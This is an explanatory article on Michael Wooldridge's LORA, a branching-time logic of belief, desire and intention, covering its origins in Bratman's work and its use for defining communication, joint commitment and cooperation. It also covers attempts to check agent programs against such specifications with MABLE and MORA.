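# LORA: Wooldridge's logic of rational agents

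## What is LORA, and how do its formulas get their meaning?

LORA, short for Logic of Rational Agents, is a formal language for describing what agents believe, desire and intend as time passes and they act. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge introduced it in *Reasoning about Rational Agents*, which MIT Press published in June 2000. An agent here is a person or a program that acts on its own, and a rational agent is one that makes good decisions about what to do. Wooldridge had mainly programs in mind, and his examples range from small ones that trade goods on the Web to autonomous space probes.

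The book follows the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which treats intention as a third attitude beside belief and desire. It presents several increasingly refined designs for a BDI agent, then introduces LORA, first informally and later with full definitions, and uses the logic to define notions such as communication and cooperation. Allen (2001), in a review also titled *Reasoning About Rational Agents*, describes LORA as a specification of how rational agents ought to behave, not a recipe for constructing them. A LORA formula can express that an agent intends to arrive on time, but it doesn't specify how the agent's software produces that intention.

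### Bratman's theory and the first BDI programs

The idea that intention should be treated as separate from desire and belief comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he describes the rival desire-belief model, on which an intention to act is reducible to certain desires and beliefs. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he instead developed a planning theory, in which intentions are elements of partial plans.

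According to *BDI Logics*, a handbook chapter by Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), Bratman thought that a desire is only a potential influence on action, whereas an intention controls conduct, resists reconsideration and shapes later reasoning. For example, someone who intends to speak in Amsterdam tomorrow and then settles on driving there no longer has any reason to study train timetables.

There is a practical argument for this as well as a philosophical one. In decision theory, agents pick the action with the highest expected utility, given their beliefs and desires. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) points out that this calculation takes time, and the longer it takes, the more likely the world is to change and invalidate its assumptions. Plans reduce the work. An agent who has planned to attend a meeting no longer has to decide whether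 to go, only how to get there. She can ignore options that would make her miss it and plan the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be there.

Bratman and his co-authors sketched a program along these lines. A filter discards options that clash with existing plans before the program weighs them, and an override mechanism reopens a plan when something important enough turns up. The override is hard to set because it must ignore enough surprises for plans to still limit deliberation, yet react to enough that the agent doesn't miss changes that matter.

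A working program, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), already had a similar division. Georgeff and Lansky described it in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (1987) and ran it on Flakey, a mobile robot at the research institute SRI. A database of facts served as the system's beliefs, and a set of current goals served as its desires. PRS also had a library of procedures, each with a condition stating when it was useful. An interpreter compared these conditions with the current goals and beliefs, chose a procedure that fitted, and put it on a stack of procedures under way. Georgeff and Lansky regarded the procedures on this stack as the system's intentions.

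Each procedure consisted of subgoals rather than fully specified movements, so PRS could start acting on a plan before its later steps were decided. In Georgeff and Lansky's scenario, a robot on a space station is fetching a wrench for an astronaut when it notices a warning light for one of the station's jets. It deals with the fault, then goes back for the wrench.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned Bratman's theory into the logic that LORA draws on. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had already defined intention in terms of beliefs, goals and time. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Rao and Georgeff instead made intention a primitive attitude, on a par with belief and goal, as Bratman's argument against reduction would suggest. Georgeff worked on both the logic and the software, but in *BDI Agents* (1995) he and Rao conceded that theories of such agents and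 implementations of them had developed in parallel "with little or no connection between them".

### Possible worlds and branching time

Logicians had a standard way of modelling belief, using possible worlds, before anyone applied it to BDI agents. A possible world is a way things might be. Suppose an agent in a windowless room does not know whether it is raining. Two possible worlds fit everything the agent believes, one in which it is raining and one in which it is dry. The agent believes that it is in a room, because that is true in both worlds. It does not believe that it is raining, because that is true in only one. In general, an agent believes whatever is true in every world that fits its beliefs, and the more it believes, the fewer such worlds there are.

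For each agent and moment, an accessibility relation picks out the worlds that fit one of the agent's attitudes, such as its beliefs. Rao and Georgeff used three such relations, one each for beliefs, goals and intentions. They later replaced the goal operator with one for desire, and LORA also uses desires in place of goals.

In the simplest models, a world is a single state of affairs. In Cohen and Levesque's, it is a line of events running from the past into the future. Rao and Georgeff made each world a tree, with one past and many possible futures. The tree's nodes are moments, and every moment has at least one successor. If one branch from a moment is labelled with taking a bus and another with taking a train, the agent can choose between them. A path is an unending sequence of moments that follows one branch at each fork. A situation is a world together with a moment in it. Formulas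 in LORA are true or false at a situation or along a path.

Rao and Georgeff also labelled branches by whether an action succeeds or fails. The world ends up different depending on whether a thief robs a bank, tries and fails, or never tries. A logic that recorded only successful actions could not distinguish the last two cases.

The model represents what an agent does not know as differences between worlds, and what it can still choose as branching within a world. Rao and Georgeff (2013) drew this distinction in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, a 1991 conference paper that went online in 2013, by converting decision trees into sets of worlds. A decision tree has chance nodes, where the outcome is outside the agent's control, and decision nodes, where the agent chooses. Their procedure removes each chance node by making a separate copy of the tree for each of its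 outcomes. The final copies contain only decision nodes, and each copy is a possible world.

One example is a politician named Phil, who sits in the House of Representatives and wonders whether to run for the Senate. He may first commission an opinion poll. He does not know whether the poll would favour the move or whether he would win the Senate seat, so he has four belief worlds, one for each combination of answers. Within each world he can stand for the House, stand for the Senate or retire. He does not seriously consider retiring, so his goal worlds are copies of his belief worlds without the retirement branch.

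A subworld keeps only some of another world's future paths. In Rao and Georgeff's definition, its moments are a subset of the original world's. At each remaining moment, the same basic facts hold and the same worlds are accessible, and the remaining branches have the same labels. An agent removes some future paths in moving from belief worlds to goal worlds, and more in moving from goal worlds to intention worlds.

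### The four parts of the language

*Spezifikation von Handlungen von Agenten* (Bittkowski, 2003), a set of seminar slides on the book, lists the components that LORA combines. The first is ordinary first-order logic, which describes the state of things at a moment using names, predicates, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists".

The second component adds the three attitudes. (Bel i φ) means that agent i believes φ, (Des i φ) that i desires φ, and (Int i φ) that i intends φ. LORA needs new operators for these because φ is itself a formula, whereas an ordinary predicate takes objects as its arguments. Andrew (2002), in *Reasoning about Rational Agents*, a review of the book for the journal *Kybernetes*, notes that meeting some of the same needs within first-order logic would take extremely tedious constructions. Since φ can be any formula about the state of things, attitudes can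 nest, as in (Bel i (Int j φ)), which means that i believes that j intends φ. The position of a quantifier also affects the meaning. "There is an x such that (Bel i late(x))" requires a particular train that i believes to be late, while (Bel i "there is an x such that late(x)") requires only that i believes some train is late.

LORA takes its third component, time, from CTL*, a logic that computer scientists devised for reasoning about programs. Some of its operators describe a single path. ○φ means that φ holds at the next moment, ◇φ that it holds now or at some later moment, and □φ that it holds now and at all later moments. φ U ψ means that φ holds until ψ does. The weak version, φ W ψ, is also true if ψ never holds and φ always does. Two other operators quantify over paths. A means "on every future path" and E means "on at least one future path". Rao and Georgeff, who wrote "inevitable"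 for A and "optional" for E, illustrated the four basic combinations with everyday statements.

| Formula | When it is true | Example from Rao and Georgeff |
|---|---|---|
| E◇φ | on at least one future path, φ holds at some time | John has the option of visiting London eventually |
| E□φ | on at least one future path, φ holds at all times | Mary has the option of always living in Australia |
| A◇φ | on every future path, φ holds at some time | the world will come to an end |
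| A□φ | on every future path, φ holds at all times | one plus one is two |

The fourth component describes actions. In Bittkowski's summary, (Happens α) means that action α happens next, (Achvs α φ) that α is possible and φ holds after it, and (Agts α g) that the group g can carry out α. Four constructions build complex actions from simple ones. The expression α ; β means α followed by β, α | β means either α or β, α* means α repeated zero or more times, and φ? is a test that succeeds if φ is true. These can express the control structures of a programming language. For example, "if φ then α, otherwise β" becomes (φ? ; α) | (¬φ? ; β), and "while φ, do α" becomes (φ? ; α)* ; ¬φ?.

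### Truth clauses and the rules for each attitude

Some logics have a complete list of axioms and rules, from which every formula true in all models can be derived. Andrew reports that LORA has no such list and is unlikely to get one, because it combines features of several specialised logics. Its formulas therefore get their meaning from truth clauses, which state when each kind of formula is true in a model.

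Eφ is true at world w and moment t if at least one path that starts from t in w makes φ true. Aφ is short for ¬E¬φ, so it is true at w and t if every such path makes φ true.

For belief, let Bᵢ(w, t) be the set of worlds that fit what agent i believes at moment t in world w. Rao and Georgeff's clause, with the agent's name added, is then:

(Bel i φ) is true at w, t if and only if φ is true at w′, t for every world w′ in Bᵢ(w, t).

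Each accessible world has to contain the moment t, because φ is evaluated at t in all of them. The clauses for (Des i φ) and (Int i φ) are the same as the clause for belief, except that they use Dᵢ(w, t), the set of worlds that fit the agent's desires, and Iᵢ(w, t), the set that fit its intentions. All three sets depend on t, so an agent can change its mind as time passes.

What an agent's beliefs must be like depends on the conditions that the accessibility relation has to meet. LORA's belief operator obeys a set of rules with the name KD45, one character for each rule:

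- K: beliefs are closed under implication. An agent that believes φ, and believes that φ implies ψ, also believes ψ. This follows from the truth clause alone, since any world that makes both premises true makes ψ true.
- D: beliefs are consistent. An agent never believes both φ and ¬φ. The condition is that at least one world is always accessible. With none, every formula would count as true in all of them, and the agent would believe everything.
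- 4: an agent that believes φ believes that it believes φ.
- 5: an agent that does not believe φ believes that it does not.

Rules 4 and 5 make the agent aware of what it believes and what it doesn't. Together, the conditions behind them mean that if an agent in one world considers a second world possible, exactly the same worlds are accessible from both. KD45 has no rule that beliefs are true, so the actual world may not be among the agent's belief worlds, in which case the agent can be wrong.

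Desire and intention obey only K and D, so they are consistent and closed under implication, with no built-in self-awareness. Consistency is a strange requirement for desires. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff note that a system may have many, possibly incompatible, desires at once, yet the paper's axioms require desires to be consistent. Under these rules, a formula (Des i φ) is closer to a goal the agent has already selected than to a wish.

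Under these truth clauses, a formula that is true in every model is true in every accessible world, so an agent believes, desires and intends all logical truths, however complicated. Logicians call this problem logical omniscience. Rao and Georgeff acknowledged it and accepted it in order to keep a conventional semantics. Allen objected that an agent with infinitely many beliefs fits badly with Wooldridge's wish to respect the limits of finite agents. The objection has force, because Bratman's practical case for intention began from an agent that cannot think everything through. LORA describes the outcome of such an agent's planning but treats the agent as having unlimited powers of deduction.

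These clauses do not connect one attitude with another. According to the chapter outline in *Notes taken from 'Reasoning About Rational Agents' (2000), by Michael Wooldridge* (2007), the book defines LORA in Chapter 4 and considers rules that would connect attitudes in Chapter 5, such as a rule that an agent desires whatever it intends.

### An example: the bus and the train

Suppose agent i is about to travel to an appointment. The time is t₀ in world w, and the agent does not know whether it is raining at its destination. It has two belief worlds, b₁, where it is raining, and b₂, where it is dry. In each belief world, two branches leave t₀. The agent takes the bus and arrives late on one branch, and takes the train and arrives on time on the other. The formula on-time is true at the moment the train arrives and false everywhere along the bus branch, including t₀.

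The agent has settled on the train. Its two intention worlds, b₁′ and b₂′, are the subworlds of b₁ and b₂ that keep only the train branch. Three formulas can now be worked out at w, t₀:

- (Int i A◇on-time) is true. The clause for Int calls for A◇on-time to be true at t₀ in both b₁′ and b₂′. Each has only the train branch, and on-time becomes true along it.
- (Bel i E◇on-time) is true. Both b₁ and b₂ contain a path, the one by train, on which on-time becomes true.
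- (Bel i A◇on-time) is false. In b₁ there is also the path by bus, on which on-time never becomes true. One such world is enough to make the belief formula false, and b₂ is another.

The agent thus intends that it will certainly be on time, but believes only that it can be. These statements are consistent because they concern different trees. The belief worlds contain every future the agent believes is open to it, and the intention worlds contain only the branches left after it has chosen. The same contrast holds for the action itself, since (Int i A(Happens train)) is true and (Bel i A(Happens train)) is false.

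The agent can choose among the branches of a world but not which world it is in, so pruning doesn't settle whether it rains. It rains in b₁′ and is dry in b₂′, so the agent's intention worlds differ on rain just as its belief worlds do. Uncertainty about which world it is in can affect the journey. If we add a third belief world, b₃, in which a strike makes the train late as well, E◇on-time is false in b₃. (Bel i E◇on-time) then becomes false, even though b₁ and b₂ have not changed.

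The strike may also be real without the agent having thought of it. In that case, every train and bus in w arrives late, but the belief worlds are still only b₁ and b₂. A◇on-time is then false at w, t₀, but (Int i A◇on-time) remains true there because its truth depends only on the intention worlds. Rao and Georgeff accepted that intention and success are separate, since an agent commits itself to an attempt and the environment determines the outcome.

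## How does LORA describe agents that communicate and cooperate?

LORA's three attitudes belong to individual agents. In later chapters of the book, Wooldridge covers the collective mental states of groups, then communication and cooperation. He defines the group states by combining the individual attitudes, without adding new basic ones.

### Mutual belief

Suppose agents i and j have each read, in private, that their train is cancelled. Both believe it, but neither believes that the other does, so i may still go to the station to look for j. Bittkowski writes (E-Bel g φ) for "everyone in group g believes φ", which is short for (Bel i φ) ∧ (Bel j φ) and so on through the group. Here the first level holds but the second, that everyone believes that everyone believes φ, does not. Mutual belief requires every level:

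(M-Bel g φ) = (E-Bel g φ) ∧ (E-Bel g (E-Bel g φ)) ∧ (E-Bel g (E-Bel g (E-Bel g φ))) ∧ …

The same construction gives mutual desire and mutual intention, (M-Int g φ). For a group of one, mutual belief is just belief, because under rule 4 of KD45 an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ, and so on for every higher level.

If i and j hear the cancellation over a loudspeaker while standing together, they can reach every level at once. They can't do this by exchanging messages that may get lost, as the coordinated attack problem shows. In this problem, which Jim Gray formalised in 1978, two generals must attack at the same time but can communicate only by messengers who may not get through. General A sends a proposed time. When it arrives, B knows the time, but A does not know that B knows. B sends an acknowledgement but does not know whether it arrived. Each successful message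 adds only one level, so no finite exchange can reach every level.

In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Halpern and Moses proved that under any correct protocol the generals attack only when it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Common knowledge is defined like mutual belief, but with knowledge in place of belief. *Common knowledge revisited* recounts their further proof that, where communication is not guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have become so without any communication. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), the generals' problem was the first in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

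The theorem is about knowledge, whereas LORA's operator is about belief, which can be false. Agents that assume their messages arrive can therefore reach mutual belief, though a message may have been lost. Agents that allow for lost messages still face the generals' problem. In *The Cooperative Problem-Solving Process* (1999), Wooldridge and Jennings concede that no system in which communication can fail will achieve mutual mental states, and they use these states as an idealisation.

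### Messages as attempts

The philosophers John Austin and John Searle treated utterances as actions, called speech acts, that change the world much as other actions do. Cohen and Levesque (1988), in *Rational Interaction As The Basis For Communication*, argued that a theory of rational action does not need a separate set of basic speech acts. They derived Searle's conditions for making a request from principles of rationality and a theory of imperatives.

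LORA takes the same route, starting from the notion of an attempt. Smith and Cohen, in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, explain why communication needs one. Someone who asks a friend to shut a door may know that the request got through, but has no guarantee that the friend will act on it. An attempt therefore has two results, the one the agent hopes for (φ) and a weaker one that it commits itself to achieving (ψ). In Bittkowski's summary, LORA's definition is:

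{Attempt i α φ ψ} = [(Bel i ¬φ) ∧ (Agt α i) ∧ (Des i (Achvs α φ)) ∧ (Int i (Achvs α ψ))]? ; α

The curly brackets show that an attempt is an action, made up of a test followed by α. The test succeeds if i believes that φ is false, i is the agent of α, i desires that α achieve φ, and i intends that α achieve at least ψ. Smith and Cohen give a similar definition and add that an agent who finds it has not achieved even ψ will probably try again.

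Informing and requesting are attempts with particular values of φ and ψ. In the table, i is the speaker, g is the audience, α is the action i performs to communicate, and χ is the content of the message.

| Message | Hoped-for result φ | Minimum result ψ |
|---|---|---|
| {Inform i g α χ} | (M-Bel g χ) | (M-Bel g (Int i (M-Bel g χ))) |
| {RequestTh i g α χ} | (M-Int g χ) | (M-Bel g (Int i (M-Int g χ))) |

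When agent i informs a group that the train is cancelled, it hopes the group will come to mutually believe this. It commits itself only to making them mutually believe that it has this intention. They may understand i and still think it is mistaken. The definition doesn't require i to believe what it says, so lying to the group also counts as informing it. Smith and Cohen exclude lies from their own language by assuming that agents are sincere.

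RequestTh is a request that something be the case. To request an action α′, the speaker requests that α′ eventually happen, so {RequestTo i g α α′} is {RequestTh i g α A◇(Happens α′)}.

Bittkowski's example comes from a settlers game, in which player i asks player j to form a partnership. Let α₁ be i's message and α₂ the forming of the partnership. Before sending α₁, i believes that j does not yet have the intention that i wants it to have. It desires that α₁ lead j to intend A◇(Happens α₂), and it intends that j at least believe that i is trying to bring this about. Player j then has two possible replies:

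- To agree, j informs i that (Agt α₂ j) ∧ (Int j A◇(Happens α₂)), meaning that j is the agent of α₂ and intends that it eventually happen.
- To refuse, j informs i that ¬(Int j A◇(Happens α₂)), meaning that j has no such intention.

After a refusal, i has achieved ψ without φ. It made a genuine request, and j understood it and turned it down.

These replies report only j's present state of mind. An agent that refuses might form the intention a moment later, and one that agrees might drop it without telling i. Smith and Cohen define replies with longer-lasting effects. An agent that refuses states that it will never commit itself to the requested action, which frees the requester from the obligations it took on by asking. A confirmation, together with the request, gives both agents a joint goal. Determining whether a program that sends such messages has the attitudes they imply requires checking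 the program.

### Joint commitments and conventions

A group can coordinate without cooperating. Wooldridge and Jennings borrow an example from Searle in which people are sitting in a park when it starts to rain, and all run to a tree in the middle because it is the only shelter. Each of them just wants to stay dry. If the same people were dancers whose choreography brought them together at the tree, they would make the same movements, but in pursuit of a shared goal. An observer who records only behaviour cannot tell the two cases apart, which is one reason Wooldridge and Jennings define cooperation by the agents' internal states. Their other reason is that programmers can use such a definition to work out what information a cooperating agent has to store.

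Wooldridge and Jennings's paper appeared a year before the book and uses a different logic. Its basic attitudes are belief, written (Bel i φ), and goal, written (Goal i φ). Goal plays roughly the same role as Des in LORA. Intention is basic in LORA, but Wooldridge and Jennings define it through commitment and treat an individual's intention as the joint intention of a group of one. They also require an agent's goals to be compatible with its beliefs, so an agent cannot have φ as a goal while believing that φ is false.

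Joint commitment comes from *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990). Its example is a convoy in which driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Suppose that each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and that both know this. If A then realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to abandon the goal, and the arrangement doesn't stop him from speeding away. Even if the drivers are considerate, A may see B pull over with a broken-down car, conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on.

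Levesque and colleagues solve this by giving members a duty to report. A driver who privately discovers that the goal has been achieved or is impossible may stop pursuing it, but acquires the goal of making the discovery a mutual belief. Each driver can then keep going without constantly checking on the other, because he can count on being told if the effort has become pointless.

Wooldridge and Jennings separate the commitment, which is a pledge, from the convention, which states when members may give it up and what they must do then. A convention is a set of rules, each pairing a condition with a goal. A member that believes the condition adopts the goal and keeps it until the commitment ends. Their minimal convention for a joint goal φ has three rules:

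- A member that believes φ has been achieved adopts the goal of making this mutually believed.
- A member that believes φ will never be achieved adopts the goal of making that mutually believed.
- A member that believes the reason for pursuing φ no longer holds adopts the goal of making that mutually believed.

The commitment ends when the group mutually believes one of these three things. A designer who wants agents to have different grounds for leaving, or different duties when they leave, can change the convention without redefining commitment.

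The 1999 definition has a flaw that an earlier version lacked. In *Formalizing the Cooperative Problem Solving Process* (1994), Wooldridge and Jennings required each member either to have φ as a goal or to be following one of the convention's rules, but the 1999 paper requires both. A member that discovers φ is impossible must then keep φ as a goal until everyone knows, which the paper's rule about goals and beliefs forbids. The earlier wording is closer to Levesque and colleagues' solution.

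Both versions also use the strong "until", so a group is jointly committed only if every future path reaches the mutual belief that ends the commitment. If messages can get lost, some paths may never reach it, and then the group has no joint commitment. Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that agents can always reach the right mutual belief, though they mention an expiry date as a possible solution.

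*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) raises a further objection, arguing that recognising intentions, following commitment protocols and revising beliefs become too demanding as the number of agents grows. It proposes that agents instead respond to local signals in a shared environment, without forming beliefs about one another's commitments. This may suit tasks where agents only have to satisfy constraints, but it gives up the distinction between the dancers and the people sheltering from the rain.

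### Four stages of cooperation

Wooldridge and Jennings divide cooperation into recognition, team formation, plan formation and execution. They do not assume that agents are helpful, so an agent joins in only if it chooses to, and cooperation can break down at any stage.

In the recognition stage, an agent sees that others could help with one of its goals. It may be unable to lift a heavy table, or able to lift it only by injuring its back. The formal condition, "potential for cooperation", is:

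(PfC i φ) = (Goal i φ) ∧ (Bel i ¬φ) ∧ ∃g (Bel i (J-Able g φ)) ∧ [(Unable i φ) ∨ (Bel i ∀α ((Achieves α φ) ∧ (Agt α i) ⇒ (Goal i (Doesn't α))))]

In LORA, an agent i sees potential for cooperation when it has the goal φ, believes that φ is currently false, and believes that a particular group g can jointly achieve φ. Agent i must also either be unable to achieve φ alone or have the goal of avoiding every action by which it could. The group's joint ability, written (J-Able g φ), means that its members mutually believe of a particular action that they can perform it and that it will either achieve φ or let them identify an action that will.

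No agent can meet this condition as written, because in the logic an agent cannot have φ as a goal while believing φ is false. Levesque and colleagues avoid the problem by writing the goal as ◇φ, so an agent can want the table moved later while believing that it has not moved yet.

Even with that repair, recognition fails if agent i cannot identify a suitable group. Wooldridge and Jennings admit that this requirement is too strict. It excludes the Contract Net, a well-known protocol in which a manager announces a task to everyone and awards it to the best bidder.

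In the second stage, i tries to form a team. The paper assumes that an agent that believes there is potential for cooperation will eventually make an attempt whose hoped-for result is:

(Pre-Team g φ i) = (M-Bel g ((J-Able g φ) ∧ ∀j ((j ∈ g) ⇒ (Commit j φ (Goal i φ)))))

When an agent i asks a group to help achieve its goal φ, full success means the group mutually believes that it can achieve φ and that each member is committed to φ for as long as i wants it. If the others decline, i achieves at most the minimum result, a mutual belief that i has the goal and thinks the group can achieve it. Wooldridge and Jennings leave open why an agent would accept, since the reasons depend on the application. They also assume that i is honest about its goal.

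Willing members still need a plan, so in the third stage they jointly attempt to become a full team. At a minimum, one member makes the group mutually aware of an action it believes would achieve φ. Members who favour an action try to bring it about, and those who oppose it try to prevent it, at least by making their preference known. Irreconcilable differences may keep the group from ever agreeing. Wooldridge and Jennings consider negotiation too complex to formalise in full, so they give only the weakest conditions under which it has taken place.

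Execution requires a team in the full sense:

(Team g φ i) = ∃α ((M-Bel g (Achieves α φ)) ∧ (J-Intend g α (Goal i φ)))

The members mutually believe that some action α will achieve φ, and they jointly intend α for as long as i has the goal. Jointly intending α means being jointly committed to first mutually believing that they are about to do α, and then doing it. Four people carrying the table may still drop it, or one may give up. If one of them learns that i no longer wants the table moved, that member must, under the convention, tell the rest, and the team's action ends. The model leaves out returns to an earlier stage, though in practice a group whose plan fails might negotiate another.

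### Game theory and the limits of a one-agent logic

Game theory also studies when agents cooperate. It assigns each agent a numerical payoff for every outcome and assumes the agent maximises its expected payoff. Wooldridge and Jennings accept that this is a powerful way to analyse cooperation but consider it a poor engineering tool. They argue that for many real problems nobody can supply the payoffs, and that the theory leaves out the practical work of computing which action to take.

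The second complaint also applies to their own model. They acknowledge that its logic is too complex for a computer to run directly, and offer the model as a specification from which programmers can derive data structures and algorithms. Their model also leaves open why a free agent would agree to help, a question that game theory addresses. In *Game theoretic and decision theoretic agents*, Parsons and Wooldridge (2000) reported that more and more agent researchers were adopting game-theoretic techniques. Their *An Introduction to Game Theory and Decision Theory* set out to explain why these techniques are useful for building agent systems.

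Meyer, Broersen and Herzig concede in their handbook chapter that BDI logics are still essentially single-agent systems. The definitions of group attitudes support this, since they reduce a group's beliefs and intentions to the attitudes of its members. Wooldridge and Jennings chose this approach because they held that only individuals can act.

Other logicians treat a group's commitment as a basic notion. *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (2026) has an operator for the joint commitment of a whole group. It can describe friends in a group chat who have each made commitments to one another in pairs but not as a group. Unlike LORA, it has a complete list of axioms and rules.

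## Can a program be checked against a LORA specification?

One specification in Wooldridge's book concerns two agents and a valve. If agent i believes that valve 32 is open, then i should intend that agent j believe it as well:

(Bel i Open(valve32)) ⇒ (Int i (Bel j Open(valve32)))

The formula leaves almost everything about the program open. Agent i could send j a message at once, wait for a quiet moment, or ask a third agent to pass the information on. The message could fail to arrive, since the formula requires only the intention, not its success. A programmer who has written i and j still needs a way to check whether i has the required intention whenever it has the belief.

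### Running or proving a specification

A programmer could avoid this problem by having the computer run the specification itself. The language METATEM works this way. Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues compare it with their own language in *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (2006). A METATEM agent is a set of rules that link conditions on the past to conditions on the future. Running the agent builds, step by step, a course of events that makes the rules true, so the agent meets its specification by construction. But the agent has to do computationally demanding reasoning while it runs, and the programmer has to write in logic.

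LORA is too expressive for this method. It contains first-order logic, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every first-order formula, whether it is true in all models. Therefore, no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary LORA specification has a model. Leaving out the quantifiers over objects helps only partly. The question is decidable for CTL*, LORA's time component, but the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Another problem is that a LORA model consists of possible worlds, and it is unclear how a computer should put an agent's intention worlds into effect.

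Proof is difficult too, because LORA has no complete list of axioms. Smaller logics are easier to axiomatize. *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents* (Cao 2025) presents axioms for a logic of belief, preference, intention and branching time that has no quantifiers over objects and uses CTL, a simpler relative of CTL*. Under these axioms, an agent that intends φ prefers φ, believes that φ is false now, and believes that φ is true at some time on at least one future path. Cao argues that the axioms yield every valid formula, and that any consistent formula has a finite model whose maximum size depends on the formula. A computer could then, in principle, decide whether any formula is valid by checking all models up to that size. Two of the printed axioms for time fail in some models, but they are sound if read as rules of inference, which is how logicians usually state them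 for CTL.

Even a complete logic only proves formulas from other formulas. To prove that a program meets the valve specification, someone would first have to describe the program in the logic, including what its agents believe and intend.

### From a program to a model

Model checking is the narrower problem of deciding whether a formula holds in one particular model. Cao's algorithm, like many others, labels each state of the model with the parts of the formula that are true there, starting with the smallest. For the valve specification, such an algorithm first labels the states in which the valve is open. It then labels a state with (Bel j Open(valve32)) if the valve is open in every state that fits j's beliefs there, and does the same for i's belief and i's intention. The specification fails at any state that has the label for i's belief but lacks the one for i's intention. In 1993, Rao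 and Georgeff showed that for BDI logics without quantifiers over objects, checking time grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

However, they had no general way to obtain the model from a program. A program contains variables and instructions, but nothing labelled as an accessibility relation. As Wooldridge and colleagues point out, nobody had made the relationship to the logic precise even for PRS, so nobody could claim that a formula expressed a property of a PRS program, or test whether it was true of one.

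Wooldridge (2000) took up this problem in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, published the same year as his book. He called a theory of agency computationally grounded if one can interpret it in terms of a concrete computational model, and he considered this essential for any theory meant to express properties of real multi-agent systems. LORA does not meet this standard, because its definitions assume sets of accessible worlds without specifying which worlds a given program has.

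Knowledge has a grounded interpretation. *MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) describes a model checker, also called MCMAS, that uses it. Each agent has a local state, and a global state consists of the local states of all the agents and the environment. An agent cannot tell two global states apart if its local state is the same in both. It knows φ if φ is true in every reachable global state that it cannot tell apart from the present one. MCMAS computes this indistinguishability relation directly from a description of the system. It stores sets of states as compact diagrams instead of listing the states one by one, which lets it handle large systems. In one test, it checked a protocol that lets diners find out whether one of them paid the bill without learning who did. The check took about 14 seconds with 60 diners.

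This interpretation covers only part of LORA. Beliefs in LORA can be false, but here whatever an agent knows is true, because the present state is always among those the agent cannot rule out. We also can't tell from an agent's local state which futures it wants or has settled on. MCMAS has operators for what agents know and what groups can bring about, but none for desire or intention.

### MABLE and MORA

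Wooldridge and three colleagues responded to the grounding problem in 2002 with MABLE, a programming language whose agents store their attitudes as data. It resembles C but has extra commands for adding and removing beliefs, desires and intentions.

The attitudes are nested sets of facts. To evaluate whether agent 1 believes that a = 10, agent 2 finds the subset of its own beliefs that represents agent 1's beliefs and checks whether a = 10 is there. An agent learns the value of a global variable by observing it, so its belief can be wrong if another agent then changes the variable. The first agent keeps its old belief until it observes the variable again.

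Programmers state what they want to check in MORA, a cut-down version of LORA. One of Wooldridge and colleagues' examples has the same form as the valve specification. In LORA's notation, it is:

□((Bel a₁ reactorFailed) ⇒ (Int a₁ (Bel a₂ reactorFailed)))

The MABLE compiler translates both the program and the claim for SPIN, an existing model checker that handles linear time but has no concept of belief or intention. The compiler therefore removes everything in the claim that SPIN cannot handle:

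- It expands quantifiers. "Every agent believes φ" becomes "agent 1 believes φ and agent 2 believes φ", and so on, which works because the number of agents is finite.
- It replaces each attitude with a test on the data structure that stores it.
- It replaces each claim that an agent is about to execute a statement with a flag. Extra code turns the flag on just before the statement and off just after it.

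SPIN then searches for a run of the program that violates the claim. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), tools of this kind turn the negated formula into an automaton, combine it with the model of the system, and look for a cycle that the automaton accepts. Such a cycle is a counterexample, which the programmer can inspect. If the search covers every run and finds no counterexample, the claim is true of the program.

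### Two case studies

Wooldridge and colleagues first used MABLE to check whether agents respect the meaning of their messages. FIPA, a standards body for agent communication, required the sender of an "inform" message to believe its content, a requirement that LORA's definition of informing lacks. FIPA also required that the sender not believe the receiver already had a view on the matter, even an uncertain one. The case study covers only the first requirement.

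Two agents each start with three beliefs, pick one at random and send it to the other. The claim to be checked is that whenever agent 1 is about to inform agent 2 that a = 10, agent 1 believes that a = 10. MABLE found the claim true. After the researchers deleted the line that gave agent 1 this belief and allowed agents to send messages without believing them, MABLE found the claim false.

Wooldridge and colleagues also considered whether the receiver comes to believe the message. MABLE keeps the effects of messages in a separate file, so a programmer can change them without altering the agents. If the file makes receivers credulous, they believe whatever they are told. In this case, MABLE confirmed that whenever agent 1 informs agent 2 that a = 10, agent 2 eventually believes it, which follows almost directly from the file. A sceptical receiver believes only that the sender intends it to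 believe the message, so whether it comes to believe the content depends on the rest of its program. They wrote a claim for this case but did not report the result of checking it.

The second case study is a version of the Contract Net protocol, with one manager, two bidders and about 250 lines of code. The manager announces a task of size 10 with a reward of 5. Each bidder has a randomly chosen capacity of 8, 10 or 15 and a randomly chosen minimum price. A bidder refuses a task that is too large, accepts one if both the size and the reward suit it, and asks for more money if the size is fine but the reward is too low. The two claims are that after the announcement some agent is eventually awarded the task, and that an agent eventually performs it for a different reward. Checking each claim took about six minutes on a 500 MHz PC.

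Wooldridge and colleagues do not state the verdicts explicitly, and the published code raises doubts about both claims. If each bidder draws a capacity of 8, both refuse and nobody gets the task, so the first claim should fail. The formula for the second claim only requires the reward of 5 to be smaller, at some point, than a variable that the manager's selection function sets to 65,535. That is true in every run, whatever price the winning bidder receives. Model checking can establish that a formula holds, but the programmer must still check that the formula expresses the intended property.

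### What MABLE gave up

MORA has no branching time. Its claims are about what happens along each run, and it lacks the operators A and E, so it cannot express the traveller's belief (Bel i E◇on-time) or intention (Int i A◇on-time).

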